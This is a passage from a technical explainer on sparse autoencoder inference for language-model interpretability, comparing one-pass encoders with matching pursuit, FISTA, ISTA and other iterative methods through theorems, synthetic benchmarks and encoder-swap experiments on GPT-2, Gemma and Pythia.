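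The linear figure is less certain. Its formula comes from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), whose theorem applies only if the tolerated error is larger than √5 × k^1.5/√m, which is 2.2 for these numbers. The features range from −1 to 1, so an error of 2.2 would make the readout useless. A second theorem, for features that are either on or off, also covers one-pass encoders with a bias and an increasing activation function. The paper states it for k below √m, or 1,000 here, but the proof relies on the same lemma as the first theorem, and with a million features that lemma holds only up to about 60 active ones.

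A cruder argument avoids both problems and has no missing constant. Each on-or-off readout can be scaled to respond with 1 to its own feature. Its response must stay below its threshold when any 100 other features are present, and above it when its own feature is present with any 99 others. So any 100 of its positive responses to other features add up to at most 1, and any 99 of its negative ones add up to at least -1. All but a few responses must then be smaller than about 1/100 in size, and the squares of the readout's one million responses add up to at most 105. The responses of all m readouts form a table with ones along the diagonal, and the squares of its entries add up to at most 105m. If the activation has d dimensions, the table has rank at most d, so those squares must also add up to at least m²/d. Therefore d is at least 1,000,000/105, or about 9,500. A layer with 4,096 dimensions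 cannot support perfect one-pass readouts of this kind, whatever the directions of the features.

"Perfect" here means correct for every possible set of 100 features, including sets where all the interference has the same sign and adds up. In typical sets, most of the interference cancels. Suppose the million atoms are random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 100 of them are present at strength 1, and the encoder computes each latent as the dot product of the activation with that latent's atom. The interference at each latent then has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. With a threshold of 0.75, the encoder catches roughly 95% of the features present and makes about one false detection per activation. It would miss a feature present at half strength about 95% of the time. One-pass readout can therefore work well for typical strong features and still miss most weak ones, which matters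 if a safety-relevant feature is weak.

Linear readouts can work even when atoms overlap heavily. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which all the atoms are nearly parallel, and the readouts work because each is nearly perpendicular to the other features' atoms, like the encoder rows in the earlier three-atom example.

### When orthogonal matching pursuit must succeed

The 920-dimension figure comes from theorems about minimizing the total size of the coefficients, which is not a greedy method. The standard guarantee for greedy inference dates from 2004, when Tropp, in *Greed is Good*, gave conditions under which orthogonal matching pursuit recovers a sparse code exactly. In its simplest form, the method succeeds on every code with k active atoms if

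k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

where μ is the largest overlap, in absolute value, between any two atoms of length one.

The formula follows from comparing scores at the first step. Let the strongest feature present have amount 1. The other k − 1 features can each lower its score by at most μ, so it scores at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. An absent atom gets at most μ from each of the k features, so it scores at most kμ. The first pick must be correct if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. After each pick, the least-squares refit prevents repeated picks and leaves a residual that is still a mixture of the true atoms. The same comparison therefore works at every step, and the method finishes after k steps.

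With μ = 0.1, the limit is 5.5, so the guarantee covers up to five active features, but the GPT-2 SAE described earlier used about 36 latents per activation. Even the most evenly spread dictionary of 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions must have a pair that overlaps by at least 0.035, which limits the guarantee to at most 14 active features. Real dictionaries are less evenly spread, and a single pair with an overlap of one third reduces the guarantee to one active feature.

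Tropp's sharper condition depends only on which atoms are active. Each absent atom has a best approximation as a combination of the active atoms. If the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less than 1 for every absent atom, the method succeeds, and near-duplicates elsewhere in the dictionary do no harm. In the earlier example where the first pick was wrong, the active atoms were e₁ and e₂, and the absent atom g was (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The best approximation of g uses 2/3 of each active atom, a total of 4/3, so the condition fails.

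According to Tropp, the same condition also guarantees success for basis pursuit, a non-greedy method that finds the exact reconstruction with the smallest total coefficient size. So these particular proofs give no reason to prefer basis pursuit to the greedy method.

Orthogonal matching pursuit has a proven advantage over simple one-pass encoders. Consider a TopK encoder that uses the atoms as detectors and keeps the right number of latents. The comparison of scores at the first step of orthogonal matching pursuit shows that this encoder also finds the right set, under the same limit on k, if all the features present are equally strong. It can fail if their strengths differ. For μ = 0.1 and five features, four of them at strength 1, the encoder is guaranteed to find the fifth only if its strength is above 0.89. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds the fifth feature however weak it is, because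 it first subtracts the strong ones. A trained encoder with its own weights might also do better than this simple encoder, but it has no comparable guarantee.

This advantage assumes that the activation is an exact sum of a few atoms, with no noise to hide a weak feature. The guarantee of finishing in k steps also depends on the refit, which MP-SAE leaves out. However, greedy methods usually perform far better in numerical experiments than the worst-case limit suggests. A language-model code with 36 active latents is outside the guarantee but may still be correct.

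### The right code in the wrong dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identifiability. Code-level identifiability means that if the dictionary is known, each activation has only one sufficiently sparse code. Restricted isometry ensures this, and Tropp's condition ensures that a particular algorithm finds the code. Dictionary-level identifiability means that the activations determine the dictionary.

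A guarantee about codes does not help interpretation if the dictionary is wrong. Suppose the true features are e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and the learned atoms are u = (0.71, 0.71) and v = (0.71, −0.71). The learned atoms are perpendicular, so μ is zero and every condition on the dictionary holds. For the activation e₁, orthogonal matching pursuit returns 0.71 of u and 0.71 of v, which is the only code in the learned dictionary that reconstructs the activation exactly. But neither u nor v is a true feature, and better inference cannot change that. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in their experiments that the dictionary was the main obstacle.

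Good reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has found the true features. A ReLU autoencoder with two latents per dimension can reconstruct every activation perfectly by assigning one latent to each coordinate axis and one to its negative, whatever the true features are. The loss that Cui and colleagues analyze contains only reconstruction error, so this solution reduces it to zero. Only a preference for sparse codes can count against such a dictionary.

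In the example with u and v, sparsity helps if the data are varied enough. When e₁ or e₂ occurs alone, the true dictionary needs one atom and the learned dictionary needs two. If the features always occurred together in equal amounts, u alone would describe every activation, and the learned dictionary would be as sparse as any other. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare the learned dictionary to a vocabulary with a single word for a tree beside a sidewalk. The word is useful when the two appear together, but describing a tree on its own takes that word plus another meaning "no sidewalk".

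Peng and colleagues turn the idea into a uniqueness theorem. They assume a true dictionary of M atoms, with at most K used per activation, that satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry condition at order 2K. Every set of K features must also occur together, in sufficiently varied amounts. Now take any rival dictionary that meets the same isometry condition and reproduces every activation exactly:

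- If it has M atoms and uses at most K per activation, it is the true dictionary, possibly in a different order.
- It cannot manage with fewer than K atoms per activation, however large it is.
- If it has fewer than M atoms, some activations need at least 2K of them.

The theorem doesn't exclude a different, larger dictionary that uses K atoms per activation.

Real text can't meet the requirement that every combination occurs, because there are far too many combinations and many features never occur together. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result for dictionaries that are too small and only approximately accurate. If such a dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers the most common features, under milder conditions on how features occur together. This might also make repeated training runs agree on those features. But the theorem assumes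 the low error, so it doesn't show that training with an encoder or a pursuit will reach it. It also assumes that the number of atoms used per activation is the true K. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found some leeway in that number, but nobody knows what it should be for a language model.

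## Tests on synthetic data with known features

Synthetic data let researchers test the methods on typical inputs, with dictionaries that the methods have to learn. The experimenter chooses the feature directions and how often each feature occurs, then adds up the features present to make each activation.

### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues made activations of 8 numbers from 16 features, with exactly 3 features present each time. They compared four methods, none of them greedy:

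- an SAE with the usual one-layer encoder
- an SAE whose encoder also has a hidden layer
- an ordinary SAE with its codes recomputed by gradient descent on the penalized objective, keeping the dictionary fixed
- sparse coding, which uses gradient descent for the codes during training as well, and so learns its own dictionary

They ran the comparison in three settings. The scores are MCCs between learned and true codes.

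| Known in advance | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True codes | the two trained encoders | a hidden layer of 1,024 units led by about 0.1 |
| True dictionary | both encoders and gradient descent | gradient descent did best, and the hidden layer led the one-layer encoder by nearly 10% |
| Neither | all four | sparse coding led by over 10%, and the other three were close together |

Gradient descent beat the trained encoders when it had the true dictionary. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, it did about as well as the SAE's own encoder. Sparse coding also learned atoms that matched the true directions about 10% better than the SAE's atoms, so its lead in the last setting probably comes partly from a better dictionary and partly from better inference.

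Sparse coding outperformed the SAE for nearly every combination of feature and dimension counts that O'Neill and colleagues tried, with 3 or 9 features present. Its advantage was smaller when a few features were common and most were rare, as researchers expect in language models. All the methods also scored lower in that case, with MCCs of 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.7 to 0.8.

The size of the lead is uncertain for two reasons. Least-angle regression, a standard solver for the penalized objective, did better than all of the paper's own implementations, so none of them was close to its best possible performance. The paper also describes the feature amounts as draws from a standard normal distribution, which makes about half of them negative. Some of the lead may come from the fact that the sparse coding objective allows negative values, while a ReLU latent cannot output them.

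A larger run used 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 present in each of 500,000 examples. The hidden-layer encoders led the one-layer encoder by slightly more than in the small experiment. This run supplied the true codes and compared only trained encoders, so it is evidence that one layer is too few but does not show how iterative methods perform at that size.

### New combinations of familiar features

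A trained encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, so it may fail when familiar features appear together for the first time. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by controlling which features appeared with one target feature. During training, these always came from one half of the feature list. The test used the other half, whose features had appeared in the training data but never with the target.

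The smallest version of the experiment has three features in two dimensions. The training data pair the first feature with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pair the first with the third. Adding an encoder layer of 256 units let an SAE recover the codes almost perfectly for the pairs seen in training. It got the new pair completely wrong, assigning the activations to combinations from the training data.

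Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations, have the same weakness. Barin-Pacela and colleagues work out the geometry for a probe that detects when the first feature is above a threshold they call safety-relevant. In the arrangement they analyze, if a probe is perfect on the familiar pairs, its only errors on the new pair are missed cases above the threshold.

FISTA, the iterative, non-greedy method, handled the new combinations well when given the true dictionary. Across tests with 50 to 10,000 features, its MCC was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones. A simple classifier trained on its codes predicted whether the target feature was above the threshold with about 97% accuracy on new combinations. FISTA depends on training data only through the dictionary.

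### Why the dictionary was the bottleneck

An SAE could fail this test because of its encoder or because of its dictionary. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with FISTA. They also ran FISTA with a dictionary learned the classical way, by alternating between computing codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary.

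| Dictionary | Inference | Typical MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| Learned by alternating with FISTA | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95, but much lower with thousands of features |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | the SAE's encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |

The dictionary was the main limit on these SAEs. Replacing it while keeping FISTA made a large difference, while replacing only the encoder made little. Starting FISTA from the encoder's codes instead of from zero didn't help, because the objective has a single optimum and FISTA reached it either way. Tuning the penalty helped a little. With 5,000 features, the best setting raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below the score with the true dictionary.

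The SAEs' atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between learned and true directions was 0.2 to 0.35. The encoders also activated the wrong latents. Ten features were present at a time, but the ReLU encoder activated about 120 latents, of which roughly one was correct. The TopK encoder activated the right number, but almost all of them were wrong.

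Some of these SAEs were poor examples of the method. In the runs with 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had about 90% of their latents active on each input, so the penalty was evidently too weak to produce sparse codes. These SAEs had 100 latents for 47 dimensions, enough for the trivial solution from the previous section, which uses two latents per axis.

TopK, which enforces sparsity, learned a good dictionary at this size, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93. The encoder was the weaker part here, since about half of the latents it activated were wrong, while FISTA on the same dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. The paper's text and one of its captions are inconsistent about whether TopK's dictionary stays good with more features.

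Classical dictionary learning also failed when there were many features. Its MCC fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features, and with 5,000 features its atoms were about as far from the true directions as the SAEs' were. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem. But they used 5,000 training examples regardless of the number of features. With 10 features per example, each feature appears in about 500 examples when there are 100 features, but in only about 5 when there are 10,000.

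In a separate test with 100 features, classical dictionary learning scored about 0.5 with 100 examples, when each feature appeared about 10 times, and about 0.98 with 1,000. Its failure with thousands of features may therefore come partly from a shortage of data. In the same test, ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed between about 0.35 and 0.45 even with up to 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs fell below 0.1.

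Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained an MP-SAE but report no separate scores for it in the text. Their finding about the dictionary is based on results with FISTA, so it does not show how well a greedy method would perform with either dictionary.

### A benchmark with correlation and hierarchy

The experiments so far used features that occur mostly independently, and dictionaries with one atom for each feature. SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, drops both simplifications. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. The most common feature has a base probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy. A specific feature in the hierarchy can occur only when its more general parent does, and features with the same parent never occur together. Other features are weakly correlated.

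The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because real dictionaries are probably also too small. It trains on 200 million activations, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each at several values of L0 and with five random seeds. The best F1, about 0.88, came from the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that nested groups of its latents can each reconstruct the activation on their own. Logistic regression probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974.

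A higher L0, the number of latents that fire, increased an SAE's recall and reduced its precision, so an auditor who wants to miss fewer features has to accept more false alarms. When the features varied more in strength, F1 fell for every type, because weak features became hard to distinguish from interference.

MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction of the five types but scored poorly on MCC and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As expected, more overlap reduced the variance explained by the one-pass SAEs. For MP-SAEs, it increased the variance explained but lowered MCC and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs exploit the overlap to improve reconstruction without learning the true features.

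Matching pursuit can reduce reconstruction error by selecting a wrong atom, because it compares every atom with whatever is still unexplained. Three quarters of the features have no atom of their own, so they may make up a large part of the residual. Some atom will still resemble the residual by chance. For a residual in a random direction in 768 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 random atoms has a cosine of about 0.13, and selecting it removes 1.7% of the residual's squared length. In 256 dimensions, random directions overlap more, so the best cosine rises to about 0.22 and selecting that atom removes about 5%.

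The MP-SAE in these tests also took a fixed number of steps, so it had to keep selecting atoms even when the residual contained none of the features it had learned. Training then adjusts the atoms to make these selections more useful, which can pull them away from the true directions. This is less likely with a one-pass encoder, because it scores its latents on the whole activation rather than the residual.

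### How much matching pursuit loses

Vafaii and colleagues repeated the test with different numbers of dimensions, using their own training runs. They published the MCCs, which on this benchmark measure only the dictionary. The table gives averages over three seeds. Their non-greedy method, BeFOND, and the mean-field method both infer each code iteratively, but the mean-field method learns its dictionary with Adam, the optimizer that SAEs commonly use.

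| Method | 768 dimensions | 384 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| MP-SAE | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.80 | over 0.68 |

At the benchmark's standard 768 dimensions, MP-SAE scores below three of the four one-pass SAEs. At 256 dimensions it beats all four by at least 0.1. Its dictionary gets slightly worse when the features overlap more, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, but the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries get much worse. MP-SAEs therefore learn something about the true features, but their good reconstruction is misleading because it can improve while the dictionary gets worse.

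Dead latents, which never fire, explain part of the difference. At 256 dimensions, about 1,240 of JumpReLU's 4,096 latents were dead. MP-SAE had none at any size.

### Competition between latents

In BeFOND, a high estimate for one feature lowers the estimates for features whose atoms overlap positively with its own and raises the estimates for those whose atoms overlap negatively. Vafaii and colleagues tested how much this interaction matters by training versions without some or all of it, using one seed.

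At 256 dimensions, the version without any interactions had an MCC of 0.28, and the version with only the suppressing interactions had an MCC of 0.69. With only the interactions that raise estimates, almost every latent fired and the MCC was again 0.28. Competition mattered more as the features overlapped more.

Each version learned its own dictionary, so the test measured how inference affects learning. The result is compatible with the finding that dictionaries are the bottleneck. Bad codes during training produce bad atoms, so better inference may not help if it is introduced only after the dictionary is fixed.

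Better inference accounts for only part of BeFOND's lead. The mean-field method is iterative too, but its dictionary was no better than BatchTopK's at 768 dimensions. At 256 it was slightly worse, with about 1,650 dead latents. BeFOND also updates its dictionary differently. With ordinary gradient descent, an atom improves mainly when its feature is present, so the atoms for rare features improve slowly. BeFOND rescales the updates to compensate.

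Vafaii and colleagues tested the full BeFOND method with 16,384 latents, one for each feature. It had a higher MCC and F1 than every other method they compared, including a higher F1 on the rarest quarter of the features. After 1,000 updates, it had an MCC of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.28 on those rare features. Two variants that used ordinary gradients had not reached either score after 100,000 updates, even with settings tuned for each. So comparing BeFOND with an ordinary SAE tests the learning rule as well as the inference method.

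### An automated search for a better encoder

In 2026, one of SynthSAEBench's developers asked an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to improve SAE scores on the benchmark. The agent repeatedly proposed a change, trained an SAE with it and wrote up the result. F1 rose overnight from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from the developer, it reached 0.97, the same as the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

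The agent's most interesting change came from the 2010 LISTA paper, which it found by itself. It added a few correction steps to the encoder of a Matryoshka SAE. After the usual first pass, each step applies the encoder weights to the still-unexplained part of the activation and adjusts the code. As in LISTA, the steps are non-greedy. The new encoder contributed a few percentage points of F1. The rest of the improvement came from other changes, such as starting training with more active latents and gradually reducing their number.

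Using more than three correction steps, or separate weights for each step, raised the variance explained but made the latents track the true features less well. MP-SAEs showed the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to greedy selection. Any flexible enough encoder may reconstruct activations with the wrong atoms.

Another researcher ran a similar search, and those agents reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different idea. Their method removes latents after the encoder has produced its code, without any further training. For each firing latent, it asks how well the atom matches the activation once the contributions of all the other latents have been subtracted. With x̂ as the current reconstruction, the score for latent i is

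dᵢ · (x − x̂) + zᵢ‖dᵢ‖²

and the method sets the latent to zero if the score is below a threshold.

The earlier three-atom example shows why this helps. The activation (1, 0, 0.5) contained one unit of d₁ and half a unit of d₃, but an encoder that used the atoms as detectors also output 0.8 units of d₂. The leave-one-out scores are 0.36 for d₁, 0 for d₂ and 0.5 for d₃, so a threshold of 0.1 removes d₂ and leaves the exact code. Unlike matching pursuit, which adds atoms one by one, this method starts with too many and removes those that the others make unnecessary.

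The score of 0.989 also means that the probes' 0.974 was not an upper limit. Each probe uses one projection of the activation, while the pruning step accounts for which other latents fired.

Both results may be partly due to overfitting. The developer suspects that the agent tuned its design too closely to this particular set of synthetic features, and recommends testing on several sets with different properties. Early results on language models were mixed. A commenter added that agents can try so many ideas that some will score well by luck, so the final design needs a test that wasn't used in the search.

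The latents fired at nearly the right times (F1 of 0.97), but their atoms pointed in somewhat wrong directions (MCC of 0.84). One reason is that the dictionary is too small to include every feature, so an atom can reduce the reconstruction error by including part of a missing feature that often occurs with its own. When the benchmark's developer trained 4,096 atoms to reconstruct activations from the true feature amounts, the MCC was only about 0.87, although a dictionary of that size can score 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which trained 35 SAEs on the same synthetic data, includes an artificial SAE that scores 1 on both measures because it is given 4,096 of the true directions and the exact amounts of those features.

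### Why the studies disagree

O'Neill and colleagues found a clear advantage for iterative inference, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no advantage on an SAE's dictionary, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a greedy encoder made the features worse. Differences between the experiments explain much of this disagreement.

| Main experiment | Features | Learned atoms | Features present | Training examples |
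|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 | 16 | 3 | 1,024 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | 50 to 10,000 | one per feature | 10 | 5,000 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 4,096 | 34 on average | 200 million |

The results of the two smaller studies agree once the dictionary is taken into account. In both, iterative inference did very well with the true dictionary but added little with most dictionaries learned by SAEs. Sparse coding won in the 16-feature experiment because it learned its own dictionary, and classical dictionary learning won in the other study for the same reason, as long as it had enough examples of each feature.

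The size of the dictionary affects whether more thorough optimization helps. If every feature has an atom, a sparse code with no remaining error is probably correct. In SynthSAEBench, the dictionary has no atoms for three quarters of the features, so even the right code leaves an error. A method that keeps reducing this error has to use atoms for features that are absent from the input. Dictionaries for language models probably have the same gap, since nobody expects them to include every feature.

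SynthSAEBench draws its training and test data from the same distribution, so an encoder can safely rely on correlations between features. The tests with new combinations of features penalize this reliance. One-pass encoders may therefore perform better on the benchmark than on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that matter in an audit.

Only MP-SAE is greedy, while gradient descent, FISTA, BeFOND and the LISTA-based encoder can all revise every coefficient at each step. Since BeFOND did best on the same data where MP-SAE overfitted, iterative inference in general can't be the cause of MP-SAE's problems. They could come from greedy selection, the lack of a refit, the fixed number of steps or the dictionary it learns. None of these studies reports results for matching pursuit with the true dictionary, which would help to separate these explanations.

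## Replacing the encoder of an already trained autoencoder

Nobody knows the true codes for a real model's activations, but researchers can still isolate the effect of inference. They take a trained SAE, freeze its dictionary and replace its encoder with an iterative method that computes new codes for the same activations. The atoms are the same in both cases, so any difference in the results comes from the codes.

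Both methods also have to activate the same number of latents. A pursuit adds at most one latent per step, so researchers can match its L0 to the encoder's by limiting the number of steps. With ISTA, they adjust the penalty λ until about as many latents are active as with the encoder.

The dictionary and the old encoder were trained together, so the atoms may suit that encoder better than its replacement. Swapping the encoder therefore doesn't show how well an iterative method would do with a dictionary trained alongside it. In the synthetic tests, switching to FISTA helped little on most SAE dictionaries.

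### Gradient pursuit at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published an experiment of this kind in 2024, mainly to judge dictionaries separately from their encoders. It replaced the encoders of ReLU SAEs with gradient pursuit, the greedy method with an approximate refit after each pick. The SAEs had been trained on the neuron outputs of a one-layer language model, with sparsity penalties of different sizes.

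The measure was loss recovered, which is based on how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A score of 100% means the model does no worse, and 0% means it does as badly as with the activation knocked out, for example by setting it to zero. For an SAE on GPT-2 XL in the same post, the loss was 2.88 with the original activations, 3.06 with the reconstructions and over 10 with zeros, so the SAE recovered about 97.5%. Scores tend to look high because zeros do so much damage, and DeepMind doubts that the measure is useful for deep models.

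At a given L0, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the encoders did. DeepMind saw similar results at other places in the model and in larger models. With a random dictionary of the same size, gradient pursuit did very badly, so a good solver can't make up for meaningless atoms.

Some of the advantage came from the choice of dictionary. Each encoder ran at the L0 it had learned to produce, so every point on the encoders' curve belonged to a different dictionary, while gradient pursuit could run at any L0 on any of them. The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99. Even at 20 latents per activation, a dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than an SAE trained to use 20. DeepMind reached a similar conclusion when it kept the original encoder and zeroed all but its k largest outputs. Training an SAE at a higher L0 and then zeroing its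 smallest outputs can therefore give part of the gain without a pursuit.

DeepMind did not use gradient pursuit in training. It shared Anthropic's concern that a powerful solver might learn features the network doesn't use, and thought a frozen SAE dictionary was much less vulnerable to this. That is reasonable for the atoms themselves, but gradient pursuit can still assign an existing atom to an activation in which the model doesn't use it. DeepMind did not recommend replacing encoders with gradient pursuit before studying more closely whether its codes are as interpretable.

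### Better latents or better amounts

Gradient pursuit can beat an encoder by choosing better latents or by giving the same latents better coefficients. ReLU SAEs have a known problem with coefficients, since the penalty used in training makes them too small. In the comments on the post, the DeepMind researchers described two controls for this:

- The encoder picked the k largest latents, and an optimizer then refit their coefficients for each activation.
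- The encoder's outputs stayed as they were, except for a learned rescaling to undo the shrinkage.

Gradient pursuit consistently beat both.

The earlier three-atom example shows which errors each control can fix. The activation was one unit of d₁ plus half a unit of d₃, and the two-slot encoder chose d₁ and d₂. The rescaled row multiplies both of the encoder's outputs by the single number that gives the lowest error.

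| Method | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Encoder, rescaled | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Encoder's latents, refit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gradient pursuit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The refit corrects the coefficients completely, but it can't recover d₃ because the encoder never selected it. So when gradient pursuit beats the refit on a real model, it must be choosing latents that reconstruct the activation better. The researchers gave no figures for the controls, so we don't know how much of the total gain comes from the choice of latents.

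### The argument over weak activations

The DeepMind researchers described the controls in reply to a skeptical comment. The commenter guessed that gradient pursuit was mostly relearning what the encoder already did, and that the extra accuracy came from "fiddly uninterpretable things at low activation levels". To test this, the commenter suggested setting every coefficient below a small threshold, perhaps 3, to zero in both codes, and expected the advantage of gradient pursuit to disappear.

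In DeepMind's results for one latent in an SAE with an L0 of about 40, the two methods gave values that were highly correlated when the latent fired strongly but barely correlated when it fired weakly. The post leaves open whether weak activations are mostly noise or the methods detect weak features differently.

The researchers replied that they were confident the commenter would lose the bet. Gradient pursuit tends to give large coefficients to the latents it selects, so a threshold would remove little from its codes. SAE encoders produce many more values close to zero. The researchers thought these values were less likely to mean anything, because interference from other features makes it hard for an SAE encoder to keep latents inactive.

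This difference also makes the L0 comparison somewhat unfair to the encoder, because a latent with a tiny coefficient counts fully toward L0 but contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction. If 10 of an encoder's 40 latents are negligible, a 40-step pursuit is effectively being compared with an encoder that uses 30 latents. DeepMind acknowledged that this might have biased its results.

The researchers also acknowledged that gradient pursuit almost always adds an atom perpendicular to the ones it has already chosen, which they called a little artificial. Related features in a real model may well have overlapping directions, so the method could miss the second of two such features.

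Neither side reported running the threshold test. The refit control is good evidence that gradient pursuit does more than adjust coefficients, because the refit already gives the encoder's latents their best possible coefficients. But the control measures reconstruction, and the synthetic benchmark showed that a pursuit can improve reconstruction by choosing atoms for features that are absent. Checking whether the new latents are correct would require comparing them with the text. DeepMind inspected a few by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but did not do a systematic blind comparison because it would have taken too much time.

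### A smaller gain on Gemma

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) repeated the swap on a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B, using Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 20 with an L0 of about 60. The match in sparsity was also closer, since gradient pursuit used exactly as many latents for each activation as the encoder had. Unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%.

The paper also divides an SAE's error into two parts by fitting a linear map to predict the error from the original activation. It calls the part the map predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Uniform shrinkage is linear error. For example, if an SAE returned every activation 10% too short, the error would always be a tenth of the activation, which a linear map would predict perfectly.

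Gradient pursuit left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The paper suggests that it may have corrected only easy errors such as shrinkage, which would make the commenter's view more plausible. But the paper also argues that features missing from the dictionary contribute mostly to linear error, and the same could be true of features that are in the dictionary but that the encoder fails to select. Gradient pursuit could therefore have improved selection even if only the linear error fell.

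The small gain may reflect improvements in encoders since DeepMind's test. Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which should cause less shrinkage than ReLU. But gradient pursuit doesn't find the best possible code, which would improve accuracy by at least 3 to 5%.

The remaining nonlinear error doesn't seem to contain many features that a better encoder could find. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. The latents of the nonlinear-error SAE were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test.

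### Refining codes with ISTA

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) make a broader case for per-input inference in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*. They argue that using one encoder for every input causes several well-known faults in SAEs, including dead latents, latents that fire on a large share of tokens, feature splitting (where several latents divide one concept between them), and feature absorption (covered in a later section).

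To test this, they compared three ways of computing codes for SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B:

- Fully amortized inference uses the encoder's output as it is.
- Semi-amortized inference starts from the encoder's output and improves it with a few ISTA updates.
- Non-amortized inference ignores the encoder and solves for the code from scratch.

The experiments used a fixed dictionary, with λ tuned so that about the same number of latents fired in each case. Negative coefficients were set to zero after each ISTA update. ISTA is not greedy, so the experiments are not evidence about matching pursuit or related greedy methods.

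As with FISTA in the synthetic tests, the starting point shouldn't matter if the updates run long enough with the same λ. When semi-amortized and non-amortized results differ, the updates must have stopped early or λ must have differed. The semi-amortized results therefore come from an encoder with some corrections, and the encoder may still strongly influence which latents fire.

The figures in the table come from a machine-written summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* on the website Paper Notes. The last column shows how much a probe's F1 increases when it can use two latents instead of one, which Sun and colleagues use as a measure of splitting.

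| SAE | Inference | Normalized error | Dead latents | F1 gain from a second latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Encoder | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Semi-amortized | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | Encoder | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | Semi-amortized | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 |

Taken at face value, a few updates almost eliminated the reconstruction error on Pythia and improved every measure on both models. Absorption also fell.

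### A baseline worse than predicting the mean

An error of 1.499 is implausibly high for a properly working trained SAE. Always predicting the average activation gives a normalized error of exactly 1 if the error is divided by the variance, and at most 1 if it is divided by the mean squared length. The SAE on GPT-2, a model of similar size, had an error of 0.061.

The most likely explanation is a mistake in running the baseline. For instance, some SAEs need rescaled activations, and otherwise give reconstructions of the wrong length. If a reconstruction has the right direction but is 2.22 times as long as the activation, the squared error is 1.22², or about 1.49, times the activation's squared length. Leaving out a bias vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction could also produce a large error. It's unclear whether either of these happened.

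ISTA could hide such a mistake. Every update compares the reconstruction with the actual activation, so a reconstruction that is too long soon shrinks to the right length. The fall from 1.499 to 0.087 may show only that optimization can correct the output of an encoder that was run incorrectly. An error of 0.087 is also not unusually low, since the GPT-2 SAE had a lower error with its ordinary encoder. Until someone reruns the baseline and gets a sensible error, this comparison is not evidence about how much error amortization adds.

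The Gemma baseline is at least possible, but its error fell by 31%, still far more than the 3 to 5% on Gemma-2-9B, also with JumpReLU SAEs. The experiments used different models and solvers, and probably different levels of sparsity, so their results needn't match. But the difference is large enough to justify checking the Gemma baseline too.

For a BatchTopK SAE, increasing the number of ISTA updates from 5 to 50 reduced the normalized error from 0.477 to 0.046, according to the summary. No latents were dead in either case, and absorption was about the same. The extra updates therefore mainly improved reconstruction, without further reducing the faults that Sun and colleagues wanted to fix.

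### Why fewer dead latents may not help

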